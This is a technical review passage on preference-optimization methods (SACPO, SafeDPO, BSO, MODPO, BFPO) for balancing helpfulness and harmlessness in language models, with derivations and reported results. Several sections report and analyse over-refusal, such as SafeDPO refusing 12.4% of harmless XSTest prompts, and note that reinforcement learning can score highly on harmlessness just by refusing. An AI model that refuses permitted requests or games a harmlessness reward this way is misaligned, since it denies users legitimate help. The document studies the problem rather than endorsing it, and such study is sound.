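Harmlessness training lowered helpfulness accuracy by about ten points on both datasets. Helpfulness training lowered harmlessness accuracy by less on HH-RLHF and not at all on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness signal is much stronger. The final models still differ by at most 2.4 points between the two training orders, which supports the order theorem reasonably well, though each order was run only once.

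The theorem implies some erosion. PKU-SafeRLHF contains conflict pairs, and a model that handles them safely must lose helpfulness accuracy. This can't explain the loss on HH-RLHF, where the researchers found no pairs with opposite labels and less than 1% overlap in prompts. In every run, the second stage's updates were also at close to 90 degrees to those that would have helped the first goal, so the second stage wasn't working directly against the first. The researchers suspect a more indirect drift. Their measurements cover only the small set of added parameters they trained, and they scored fixed responses instead of generating new ones, so the effect on refusals remains unknown.

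Other researchers have tried to protect the gains from earlier stages. Sequential Preference Optimization, a method by Lou and colleagues used as a baseline in *STAGE* (2026), adds an explicit KL constraint to the loss at every stage. *OrthAlign* (2025) aims to confine each goal's updates to directions that don't interfere with the others. It reports average gains of 3% to 5% on each goal over the strongest baselines when training for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. Bhandari and colleagues' results make it less obvious why this should help, since their updates were already nearly perpendicular and helpfulness still suffered.

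Developers often fine-tune a model for their own tasks after SACPO's second stage. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Ung and colleagues that safety suffers more when task training follows safety training than when it comes first. That work concerns ordinary fine-tuning, not DPO, but it is a practical reason to put SACPO's safety stage last and to repeat it after any later training.

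## How does SafeDPO build safety labels into a single loss?

SafeDPO needs only a helpfulness ranking and a yes/no safety label for each response. Training takes a single run and requires no reward model, cost model or search for λ. Kim and colleagues released SafeDPO in May 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

### From a ban to a closed form

C-DPO and SACPO limit average cost, whereas SafeDPO returns to the hard constraint, which bans every unsafe response. Kim and colleagues build this ban into the reward:

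$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The DPO derivation accepts any score, so its solution carries over with $r_c$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An unsafe response's weight is multiplied by $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so the ideal model never gives one. Safe responses keep the weights they would have had in ordinary helpfulness training. The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model has at least some small, fixed probability of giving a safe response.

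In the household-chemicals example, this removes the full harmful answer (A) and the poor harmful answer (D). With β = 1, the helpful safe answer (B) has weight $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and the refusal (C) has weight 1, so the ideal model gives B 88% of the time and refuses 12%.

The average constraint did worse on this example. At a limit of zero, 39% of replies were harmful, and the λ that cut harmful replies to 0.7% also produced 50% refusals. The difference comes from how each objective treats the refusal's very low cost. C-DPO's score, $r - \lambda c$, rewards a refusal for being even safer than B. Under the hard constraint both replies simply pass, and helpfulness decides between them. (The size of this advantage depends on the invented costs. It would shrink if annotators ranked B as more harmless than a bare refusal, as the BeaverTails guide suggests they should.)

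### Keep, swap or drop

To train towards this ideal model with DPO, one needs pairs ordered by $r_c$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two safety labels decide how to get them:

- If both responses are safe, $r_c$ equals $r$, so the helpfulness label is already right.
- If only one response is safe, it leads by an infinite margin and wins with probability 1, whatever the helpfulness label.
- If both are unsafe, the ideal model gives neither of them, so the pair has nothing to teach.

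In practice, this means keeping a pair if the chosen response is safe, swapping the two responses if only the rejected one is safe, and dropping the pair if both are unsafe. Suppose annotators always pick the more helpful reply in the chemicals example. SafeDPO then keeps two pairs, swaps three and drops one:

| Pair | Helpfulness label | Rule | Pair used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B | swap | B over A |
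| A and C | A over C | swap | C over A |
| C and D | D over C | swap | C over D |
| B and D | B over D | keep | B over D |
| B and C | B over C | keep | B over C |
| A and D | A over D | drop | none |

DPO on the harmlessness ordering would use the same first four pairs, but it would also train C over B and D over A. So without its margin, SafeDPO is DPO on the harmlessness ordering, except that it ranks safe/safe pairs by helpfulness and drops unsafe/unsafe pairs. Both changes should help, because training C over B makes refusals more likely and training D over A makes a harmful answer more likely.

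A conference poster by Kim and colleagues illustrates the intended ranking with a user who feels upset and might do something bad. A reply that encourages the user ranks lowest and should have zero probability. The reply "I can't help with that" is allowed but ranks below one that declines to support harm and offers help with coping.

### The only pair that discourages refusal

Of the five training pairs in the table, only B over C has the refusal as the dispreferred response. Training on C over A and C over D makes refusals more likely.

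If the data lacked the pair B over C, the other four pairs would push the probabilities of A and D towards zero without favoring B or C. A model that always refused would then have the same loss as one that always gave the helpful safe answer. Because B and C start out equally likely, training would leave them at 50% each. Refusals would rise from 12% to 50% with no change to the loss function.

A real network might do worse than an even split, because one stock refusal fits thousands of dangerous prompts and is probably easier to learn than a useful safe answer to each. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) raises a similar concern about existing safety-oriented DPO. Its method instead samples several responses from the model itself, scores them with reward and cost models, and builds pairs that weigh both helpfulness and safety. It discards any prompt for which no sampled response is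 safe.

Pairs of two safe answers may be scarce. By a rough estimate from its labels, they make up about 18% of BeaverTails-30k. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests a much lower share in a file of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged every response, and the reported counts imply that both responses were safe in less than 2% of pairs. The chosen response, which was supposed to be the safer one, was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs. With those labels, SafeDPO would drop about four fifths of the data.

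GPT-4o-mini appears to have been stricter than the human annotators, who labeled one of the paper's examples of a harmful chosen response "safe". Kim and colleagues used human labels on a different file, so they probably dropped far fewer pairs. Even so, a safe/safe pair discourages refusal only if one of its responses is a refusal, and it discourages over-refusal most directly if the prompt is harmless. PKU-SafeRLHF has few harmless prompts.

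### The safety margin

The swaps tell the model which response should win, but not how much more strongly to weight a safety pair than a helpfulness pair. Kim and colleagues add a safety margin Δ for this purpose. With $d_\theta$ for the log-ratio to the reference model, as in the DPO loss, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the safety labels after the swaps, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big( \beta\big[ d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l) \big] - (s_l - s_w)\,\Delta \Big).$$

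When both responses in a pair are safe, $s_l - s_w$ is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the difference is 1, so the model must favor the safe response by a margin of Δ before the loss falls to plain DPO's starting value.

The gradient makes the effect clearer. Each pair moves the model in the same direction as in DPO, with a weight of

$$w = \sigma\big( (s_l - s_w)\,\Delta - \beta G \big), \qquad G = d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l).$$

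G starts at zero and grows as training separates the two responses. With β = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used, the weight of a safe/unsafe pair behaves as follows:

| Δ | Weight at the start | G at which the weight falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 500 |

At G = 20, the safe response has already become about 500 million times more likely relative to the unsafe one. The margin therefore at most doubles the starting weight of safe/unsafe pairs, but it keeps that weight high for much longer.

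Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal model, which gives unsafe responses zero probability. The gap between safe and unsafe responses is then already infinite, so a finite margin has no effect. But real training stops long before that point, so Δ does affect the trained model. Raising Δ also makes pairs like B over C count for relatively less, since their weight starts at 0.5 and only falls. This could lead to more refusals, but Kim and colleagues report over-refusal for only one version of SafeDPO.

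Kim and colleagues tested Δ at 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of responses judged safe (the harmless ratio) was high at every value, and even at Δ = 0, SafeDPO was roughly as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF. At Δ = 50, helpfulness got worse. Kim and colleagues explain that when the weight stays near 1, the loss lowers the probability of unsafe responses at full strength however unlikely they already are, and Rafailov and colleagues had found that this kind of update can make a model degenerate. The table shows that the weight is already close to 1 at the start when Δ is 10, so helpfulness probably got worse at Δ = 50 because the weight never falls. Kim and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 10.

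Some independent evidence suggests that fitting safety pairs more closely can make a model less safe. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models with plain DPO on different halves of a PKU-SafeRLHF sample. In one half, the two responses in each pair differed more in how closely the model tied them to the prompt. The models fit that half better, but training on it left them less safe on new prompts.

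### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the result as the starting model for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three versions of plain DPO. They set Δ to 10. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they downloaded the models that Wachi and colleagues had released. Each model answered 798 test prompts.

A reward model from the Peking University group scored helpfulness on a scale that puts the starting model at 0 and DPO-HELPFUL at 10. GPT-4 and the group's cost model each judged safety.

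| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio, cost model | Harmless ratio, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.00 | 45.49% | 53.01% |
| DPO-HELPFUL (helpfulness ordering) | 10.00 | 37.59% | 43.36% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER (helpfulness ordering, chosen response always safe) | 9.08 | 49.75% | 58.65% |
| DPO-HARMLESS (harmlessness ordering) | 0.52 | 75.69% | 83.83% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% | 96.62% |
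| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% | 96.12% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46% | 94.11% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 100.00% |

SafeDPO was the safest model under both judges and the most helpful of the models that reached at least 75% safety. It was less than half as helpful as DPO-HELPFUL, but most of that difference must come from DPO-HELPFUL answering dangerous requests, which make up most of the test.

Filtering alone isn't enough. DPO-SAFEBETTER drops every pair with an unsafe chosen response, but this raised the harmless ratio only about four points above the starting model's, according to the cost model. In the chemicals example, SafeDPO keeps the two pairs that survive this filter and adds three swapped pairs, each with a harmful answer as the rejected response.

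Kim and colleagues added the margin to the plain DPO baselines to find out how much it contributes. The harmless ratios below come from the cost model and differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Training pairs | Harmless ratio, Δ = 0 | Harmless ratio, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL | 38.60% | 51.63% | 9.18 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 50.50% | 62.13% | 8.82 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 76.82% | 93.88% | 3.43 |
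| SafeDPO | about level with Safe RLHF | 97.24% | 4.86 |

The SafeDPO paper concludes that the margin helps only modestly and that the pair rule is the key factor. This is right for the baselines built on the helpfulness ordering. The only difference between SafeDPO and DPO-SAFEBETTER with a margin is that SafeDPO includes the swapped pairs, which account for 35 points of safety.

It is less convincing for DPO-HARMLESS. Adding the margin raised that method's ratio by 17 points, to within four points of SafeDPO's, and more than tripled its helpfulness. So most of SafeDPO's lead over DPO-HARMLESS in the main table seems to come from the margin. The pair rule adds a few points of safety and about a point and a half of helpfulness.

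The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. All the DPO models used β = 0.1, whereas Wachi and colleagues used 0.01 in the experiment where plain DPO, trained on the harmlessness ordering, beat Safe RLHF. A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, which responds unsafely half the time, so more unsafe responses remain. A margin can counteract this, and a lower β might too, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying one.

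The helpfulness scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 tends to mark harmful answers as unhelpful even when they do exactly what the user asked. When a user asked for the best scams, DPO-HELPFUL listed eight, and GPT-4 gave the answer 1 or 2 for helpfulness. SafeDPO suggested starting a business or freelancing and got between 8 and 10.

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare answers only where both models had answered safely. SafeDPO won 82% of these comparisons against DPO-HARMLESS, 74% against SACPO and 60% against Safe RLHF. The result against DPO-HARMLESS is what one would expect if training on safe/safe pairs improved helpfulness, since SafeDPO follows the helpfulness label on those pairs and DPO-HARMLESS doesn't.

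Changing the scoring models can reverse the order. With an older pair of scoring models from the same Peking University group, Safe RLHF scored 10 on helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.35. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Safe RLHF having trained against nearly identical scoring models, which seems likely because its lead disappeared under every other judge. Human annotators rated the two methods almost equally on both safety and helpfulness.

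Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN and PeCAN, the one-shot methods of Huang and colleagues. At λ = 2, MoCAN scored 5.97 on helpfulness, higher than SafeDPO, but under half of its responses were safe. At λ = 3.2, PeCAN reached a harmless ratio of 90.63%, with a helpfulness of 0.61. Neither came close to SafeDPO on both measures. However, these runs started from Alpaca-7B itself rather than the fine-tuned version, so the methods' starting points differed slightly.

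SafeDPO reached harmless ratios between 95.50% and 97.88% on five models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues used the same settings for every size. They give no baselines for the other sizes, so the results show that these settings work across sizes, but not whether SafeDPO keeps its lead over plain DPO.

Training SafeDPO took about 23 minutes on 16 A100 graphics cards, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF and its two scoring models. SafeDPO's results also varied less than Safe RLHF's over three random seeds.

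None of the 798 prompts specifically tests for over-refusal. On the XSTest suite, SafeDPO refused 12.4% of harmless prompts, while no other method refused more than 4%. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that training Llama 2 7B with a baseline it calls Safe-DPO, presumably the same method, made the model more harmless but severely damaged its ability to follow instructions.

### BSO: safety as a ratio to match

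Kim and colleagues note that their pair rule and margin could be added to other DPO-type losses, such as IPO, but leave this to future work. It would be worth trying with IPO, which was resistant to over-refusal in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues address the more general question of which loss to use. With their method, BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization, May 2026), they also aim to explain where the margin comes from.

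Nguyen and colleagues begin with a finite penalty, $C$, on unsafe responses. (This $C$ has nothing to do with reply C, the refusal.) The score becomes $r - C s$, where s is the safety indicator. Kim and colleagues use the same score in their proof and let $C$ grow without limit. The ideal model for a finite $C$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - C s(x,y))/\beta}.$$

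In the chemicals example, $C = 3$ gives harmful answers 12% of the time, the helpful safe answer 78% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. C-DPO's ideal model at λ = 1 also gave harmful answers 12% of the time, but it refused 24% of the time. A penalty that depends only on whether a response is unsafe therefore works better here than one proportional to cost, even when it is not large enough to rule out unsafe responses.

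Now let $p$ be the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. Dividing the ideal probabilities of the two responses cancels the normalizing constant. With $d^*(y)$ for the ideal model's log-ratio to the reference model, taking logarithms then gives

$$\beta\,\big[\, d^*(y_w) - d^*(y_l) \,\big] = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - C\,(s_w - s_l).$$

The right-hand side contains the log-odds from the helpfulness comparisons and a correction for safety. Moving the correction to the left, flipping the signs and exponentiating turns this into an equation between two ratios. One depends only on the helpfulness comparisons, and the other, with $d_\theta$ in place of $d^*$, on the model under training and the safety labels:

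$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-\beta [ d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l) ] \,-\, C (s_w - s_l)}.$$

If the two ratios are equal for every pair, the model is ideal. For example, if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, $R_{\text{data}}$ is 0.37, or $e^{-1}$. With $C = 3$ and β = 1, the model matches this ratio when A's log-ratio is 2 lower than B's.

Training then needs a measure of how far apart the ratios are. BSO uses Bregman divergences, a family with one member for each convex curve $h$. The divergence is the height of the curve at the target above the tangent line drawn at the estimate. For $h(R) = R^2$ it is simply the squared difference between the two. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) had already applied this idea to ordinary preference data, and Nguyen and colleagues added the safety term. With a logistic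 choice of $h$, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big( \beta\big[ d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l) \big] + C (s_w - s_l) \Big),$$

which is SafeDPO's loss with $C$ in place of Δ. On this reading, the margin is the penalty for an unsafe response.

BSO and SafeDPO arrive at the same formula, but BSO's derivation assumes the original helpfulness pairs, whereas SafeDPO applies the loss after swapping and dropping pairs. Kim and colleagues tested the loss on the original pairs by adding the margin to DPO-HELPFUL, and only about 52% of responses were safe at Δ = 10. On a conflict pair, where the chosen response is unsafe, the penalty shrinks the pair's weight almost to zero but doesn't reverse it. The theory requires the same pair to be labeled both ways in the right proportions, but real datasets usually label each pair once.

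Nguyen and colleagues therefore also use SafeDPO's swaps and drops, arguing that a very large $C$ in the loss is numerically unstable. After the swaps, the safe response is preferred in every safe/unsafe pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, for any value of $C$. The penalty no longer determines how often the ideal model is unsafe but, like Δ, changes the path of training.

### BSO's weighting argument

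For a given pair, the choice of $h$ affects the size of the model's step but not its direction. Nguyen and colleagues want pairs with equal safety labels, for which $R_\theta$ starts at 1, to keep DPO's weight of 0.5. They want safe/unsafe pairs, for which $R_\theta$ is large, to get much more weight.

| Choice of $h$ | Weight for ratio R | At R = 1 | As R grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (SafeDPO) | R / (1 + R) | 0.5 | levels off at 1 |
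| KLIEP | 1 + R | 2 | grows like R |
| LSIF | 2R² + 2/R | 4 | grows like 2R² |
| SBA | (R^(1+a) + R^(−a)) / 4 | 0.5 | grows like R^(1+a) / 4 |

KLIEP and LSIF are older methods of estimating probability ratios. SBA, the scaled Basu's power divergence, comes from the 2025 work on ordinary preferences. Its parameter $a$ (λ in the paper) controls how fast the weight grows, without changing the weight at R = 1. Nguyen and colleagues chose SBA because SafeDPO's weight levels off, so a safety pair's weight can never exceed 1.

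At the start of training, a safe/unsafe pair has $R_\theta = e^{C}$. With the settings Nguyen and colleagues found best, $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$, its weight is roughly $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. They cap the overall size of each update, which presumably keeps training stable, but it doesn't restore the balance within a batch. If their code follows the formula, pairs such as B over C would have almost no influence until the gap between safe and unsafe responses had become very large. In that case, the weights can't explain BSO's helpfulness in the way the paper proposes, by keeping safe/unsafe pairs influential without disturbing the others.

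### BSO's results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and scored them with the reward and cost models that Kim and colleagues had used. They compared BSO with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. BSO had the highest helpfulness and harmless ratio on each model, by a larger margin on the smaller one. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4, gave the same result on the 3B model. According to that judge, SafeDPO was fairly safe but less helpful than BSO.

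The paper plots these comparisons without giving the numbers, so the size of the gains is hard to assess. It also shows one SafeDPO model per starting model, while the BSO settings were chosen using two sweeps on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The baselines don't include plain DPO.

The first sweep varied $C$ from 5 to 50 with $a$ fixed at 0.2. Small penalties left the model helpful but only slightly safer. The best balance came at $C = 30$, where BSO was slightly safer than SafeDPO, and results declined at 40 and above. The second sweep fixed $C$ at 30 and varied $a$ from 0 to 1. The best value was 0.2. Performance fell slightly at 0.3 and 0.5, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and above. In practice, BSO adds two settings to those of DPO, not one as stated in the abstract, and the second works well only in a narrow range.

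Nguyen and colleagues interpret the decline from $C = 40$ as excess caution, in which the model avoids risky answers without becoming safer. They did not test this on harmless prompts, and they acknowledge that stronger safety training may cause over-refusal.

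## How does MODPO train models for different weightings of the goals?

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) produces a series of models, each trained for a different balance of helpfulness and safety, whereas C-DPO, SACPO and SafeDPO each aim to produce one model that is safe enough. A developer can compare the MODPO models and pick one, or offer different models to groups with different values.

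### A weight for each goal

MODPO starts from a vector of rewards, which holds one number per goal for each response. Each goal also gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With two goals, helpfulness r and harmlessness −c, let w be the weight on helpfulness. The combined score is then $w\,r - (1-w)\,c$, and the DPO derivation gives the ideal model for that score:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(w\,r(x,y) - (1-w)\,c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

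In the household-chemicals example with β = 1, equal weights (w = 0.5) give the same ideal model as the averaged scores did in the comparison with pooled labels. It assigns a probability of 0.17 to the full harmful answer (A), 0.46 to the helpful safe answer (B), 0.28 to the refusal (C) and 0.10 to the poor harmful answer (D).

C-DPO's formula gives the same four numbers at λ = 1 and β = 2. To see why, take w out of the combined score:

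$$\frac{w\,r - (1-w)\,c}{\beta} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta / w}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

Choosing a weight w therefore fixes the penalty on harm, λ, and changes the strength of the pull towards the reference model from β to β/w. The table shows both effects at β = 1.

| w | λ | β/w | Harmful (A or D) | Helpful and safe (B) | Refusal (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 5% | 26% | 70% |
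| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 24% | 3% |

No weight raises B much above 46%, although C-DPO's ideal model reached 64% at λ = 1 and β = 1. This is because equal weights halve both scores, so the same β holds the model twice as tightly to the reference. Halving β to 0.5 restores the 64%. MODPO and a constrained method are therefore not directly comparable at the same β.

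### The MODPO loss

The obstacle is again the lack of pairs ordered by the combined score. Helpfulness annotators choose according to r alone, so Zhou and colleagues rewrite r in terms of the model they want and the other goal's score. With $d^*(y)$ for the ideal model's log-ratio to the reference model, the formula above gives

$$w\,r(x,y) - (1-w)\,c(x,y) = \beta\, d^*(y) + \beta \log Z_w(x).$$

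Solve this for r and subtract the result for one response from the result for another. The normalizing term cancels, as it did for DPO:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{1}{w}\Big( \beta\,\big[ d^*(y_1) - d^*(y_2) \big] + (1-w)\big[ c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2) \big] \Big).$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns the left-hand side into the probability that annotators find $y_1$ more helpful. Now put the model under training in place of the ideal one and an estimate $\hat c$ in place of the true cost. If $y_1$ is the response that annotators found more helpful, the loss is

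$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\left( \frac{1}{w}\Big( \beta\,\big[ d_\theta(y_1) - d_\theta(y_2) \big] + (1-w)\big[ \hat c(x,y_1) - \hat c(x,y_2) \big] \Big) \right).$$

The cost difference acts as a margin. It doesn't depend on θ, so the code adds it to each pair as a constant, and Zhou and colleagues had to add only two lines to their DPO implementation. At w = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is plain DPO on the helpfulness ordering.

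Annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A's cost score is 3 points higher than B's, so with equal weights and β = 1, the expression inside σ is 2[d(A) − d(B)] + 3. This equals the reward gap when d(A) − d(B) = −1, which makes A 0.37 times as likely as B. The model can therefore learn to prefer the safe answer even when most annotators prefer the harmful one.

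This depends on the 27% of annotators who chose B. At the start of training, a label for A over B gets a weight of 0.05 in the update and a label for B over A gets 0.95, so the update favours B even though most annotators chose A. But if the data contain the pair only once, with A preferred, MODPO's margin only weakens the push towards A, as SafeDPO's does on unswapped pairs. In practice, MODPO relies on noise in the helpfulness labels, or on the network learning from similar pairs where annotators preferred the safer response.

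### What to train once and what to retrain

MODPO trains the language model again for each weighting w, but the cost estimate needs training only once, and a developer can download one instead.

In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with plain DPO on the harmlessness ordering and used β times its log-ratio as the harmlessness score. The same model served as the w = 0 member of the series, which the MODPO loss can't produce because it divides by w. So both ends of the series are plain DPO models, one for each ordering, and MODPO trains the models in between.

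With this choice, the loss simplifies. If $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the harmlessness model, substituting $\hat c = -\beta \log(\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ turns MODPO into DPO on the helpfulness ordering with strength β/w and a blended reference model,

$$\pi_{\text{blend}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\; \pi_{\text{safe}}^{\,1-w}.$$

MODPO pulls the model towards a point between the original and the safe model, and w sets where that point lies. SACPO is closely related when it trains for safety first, but its second stage uses $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ itself as the reference.

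Zhou and colleagues also tried taking the margin from helpfulness and the pairs from harmlessness, and using a separate reward model in place of the language model. No version was consistently better. The method works without preference data if the pairs are labeled at random, so that the labels favor neither response, and every goal goes into the margin, which alone then determines which responses the model learns to prefer.

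### Choosing a weight or setting a limit

With C-DPO, a developer sets a limit on average harm and the algorithm searches for the λ that meets it. With MODPO, the developer chooses the weights, and the average harm is whatever results. In the chemicals example, equal weights give an average cost of −0.57 at β = 1 and −0.91 at β = 0.5. Meeting a limit of zero at β = 1 takes a weight of about 0.67, which the developer can find only by trying several values. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If another cost model gave scores twice as large, w = 0.5 would have the effect of λ = 2.

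Setting a weight suits someone who wants to see the options before choosing, while setting a limit suits someone who must meet a fixed standard. Neither bans unsafe responses, and in the example 42% of replies are harmful even at the weight that meets the limit of zero.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) present MOPO, which maximizes one primary goal while keeping each secondary goal above a threshold. They object to weights because there is no natural rate for trading off goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. MOPO works directly on pairwise preferences, without reward scores for single responses, and updates the model in repeated closed-form steps.

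*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises another objection to fixed weights. It argues that a fixed weighted sum provably misses parts of a frontier that curves inwards, since some other point always has a higher sum, and it proposes changing the weights throughout reinforcement learning. The objection doesn't apply to the ideal models here. Choosing at random between two models for each answer gives an average reward and cost on the straight line between theirs, so the ideal frontier can't curve inwards. A real network with limited training can't reach every ideal model, so its frontier may curve inwards.

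### The safety experiments of 2023

Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 BeaverTails examples and started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They trained models at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with β at 0.1 and 0.5, and compared MODPO with four baselines:

- Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains reward models for both goals and then optimizes their weighted sum with PPO, once for each w.
- DPO soups trains one plain DPO model on each ordering and averages their parameters, like the cruder merging that SACPO's developers tested.
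- DPO loss weighting mixes the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and multiplies each DPO loss by its goal's weight.
- Best-of-n draws up to 128 responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest combined score.

In the first test, the published BeaverTails reward and cost models supplied the training labels and scored the results. MODPO's frontier was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β, and clearly better than the frontiers of DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. MODPO tended to lead on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does well on harmlessness because a model can score highly just by refusing, a strategy that is easy to discover. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead over MORLHF was larger, but its models were also a little further from the reference model.

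The result against DPO loss weighting agrees with the chemicals example, since at equal weights that baseline is DPO on pooled labels. Zhou and colleagues explain the result differently, suggesting that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once is harder than learning the goals one at a time, and both explanations could be true.

In the second test, the researchers trained on the human labels. GPT-3.5 compared each model's helpfulness with the starting model's, and GPT-4 did the same for harmlessness. MODPO again had a better frontier than MORLHF. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF, so a series of six takes about 24 GPU hours instead of 83.

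The paper plots these frontiers. The researchers tested each model every tenth of a pass through the data and left out results that were not on any frontier. Keeping the best of many noisy measurements makes every method look somewhat better than it is, and the first experiment's test set had only about 500 examples. Red-team prompts also can't reveal over-refusal.

In a later comparison, however, *ParetoHqD* (2025) found that MODPO covered the frontier poorly. It attributed this to the main goal's preference pairs dominating training, while the other goal enters only through the margin. The conflict-pair problem described above would produce this pattern.

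### BFPO: one label for two goals

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*. Their method, BFPO, converts the same labels SafeDPO uses into one number for each pair of responses, the gap that training should create between them.

Let $y_1$ be the more helpful response of the pair, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the safety indicators, with 1 for unsafe. BFPO's label and loss are

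$$g = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\,s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_2 - \alpha, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big( d_\theta(y_1) - d_\theta(y_2) - \frac{g}{\beta} \Big)^2.$$

A positive label favors the more helpful response, and a negative label favors the less helpful one. The constant α shifts all labels, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.5.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label at α = 0 | Label at α = 0.5 |
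|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| safe | safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| unsafe | safe | −0.5 | −1 |

At α = 0.5, BFPO orders safe/safe and safe/unsafe pairs exactly as SafeDPO does. SafeDPO drops pairs with two unsafe responses, but BFPO keeps them and favors the less helpful response, on the view that a detailed harmful answer is worse than a poor one. Like IPO, BFPO uses a squared loss, which is smallest at a finite gap.

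Zhang and colleagues prove that training on these labels is equivalent to maximizing a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term, hence the name "bi-factorial". MODPO adds the two goals, so extra helpfulness raises the reward equally for safe and unsafe responses, whereas with multiplication the effect depends on safety. At α = 0, both terms are positive, so the more helpful of two harmful replies still scores higher. At α = 0.5, in the chemicals example, the safety term is +½ for the two safe replies and −½ for the two harmful ones, so extra helpfulness lowers a harmful reply's reward. If all six pairs are equally common, the ideal model at β = 1 gives B 41% of the time, C 32%, D 15% and A 12%. A smaller β makes B more likely.

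For the main test, they fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 30,000 from UltraFeedback, a set of ordinary instructions whose responses they treated as safe. Each batch drew equally from both sources. The ordinary instructions are an important difference from the SafeDPO experiments because they supply many pairs in which both answers are safe and the better one is preferred. The generation score below is the share of responses to three sets of harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmless.

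| Method | Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (helpfulness) | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO | safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO | both, mixed | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO | both, mixed | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| MORL (reinforcement learning) | both, mixed | 10.83 | 64.88% |
| BFPO | both, in equal batches | 13.33 | 95.24% |

The mixed baselines used the safer response as the chosen one in the safety data and the more helpful response in the helpfulness data. BFPO scored 55 points higher on harmlessness than DPO trained on this mixture. IPO, trained on the same single ordering as DPO, scored 50 points higher than DPO and was about as helpful as BFPO. Most of BFPO's gain over DPO therefore seems to come from the squared loss rather than from its labels.

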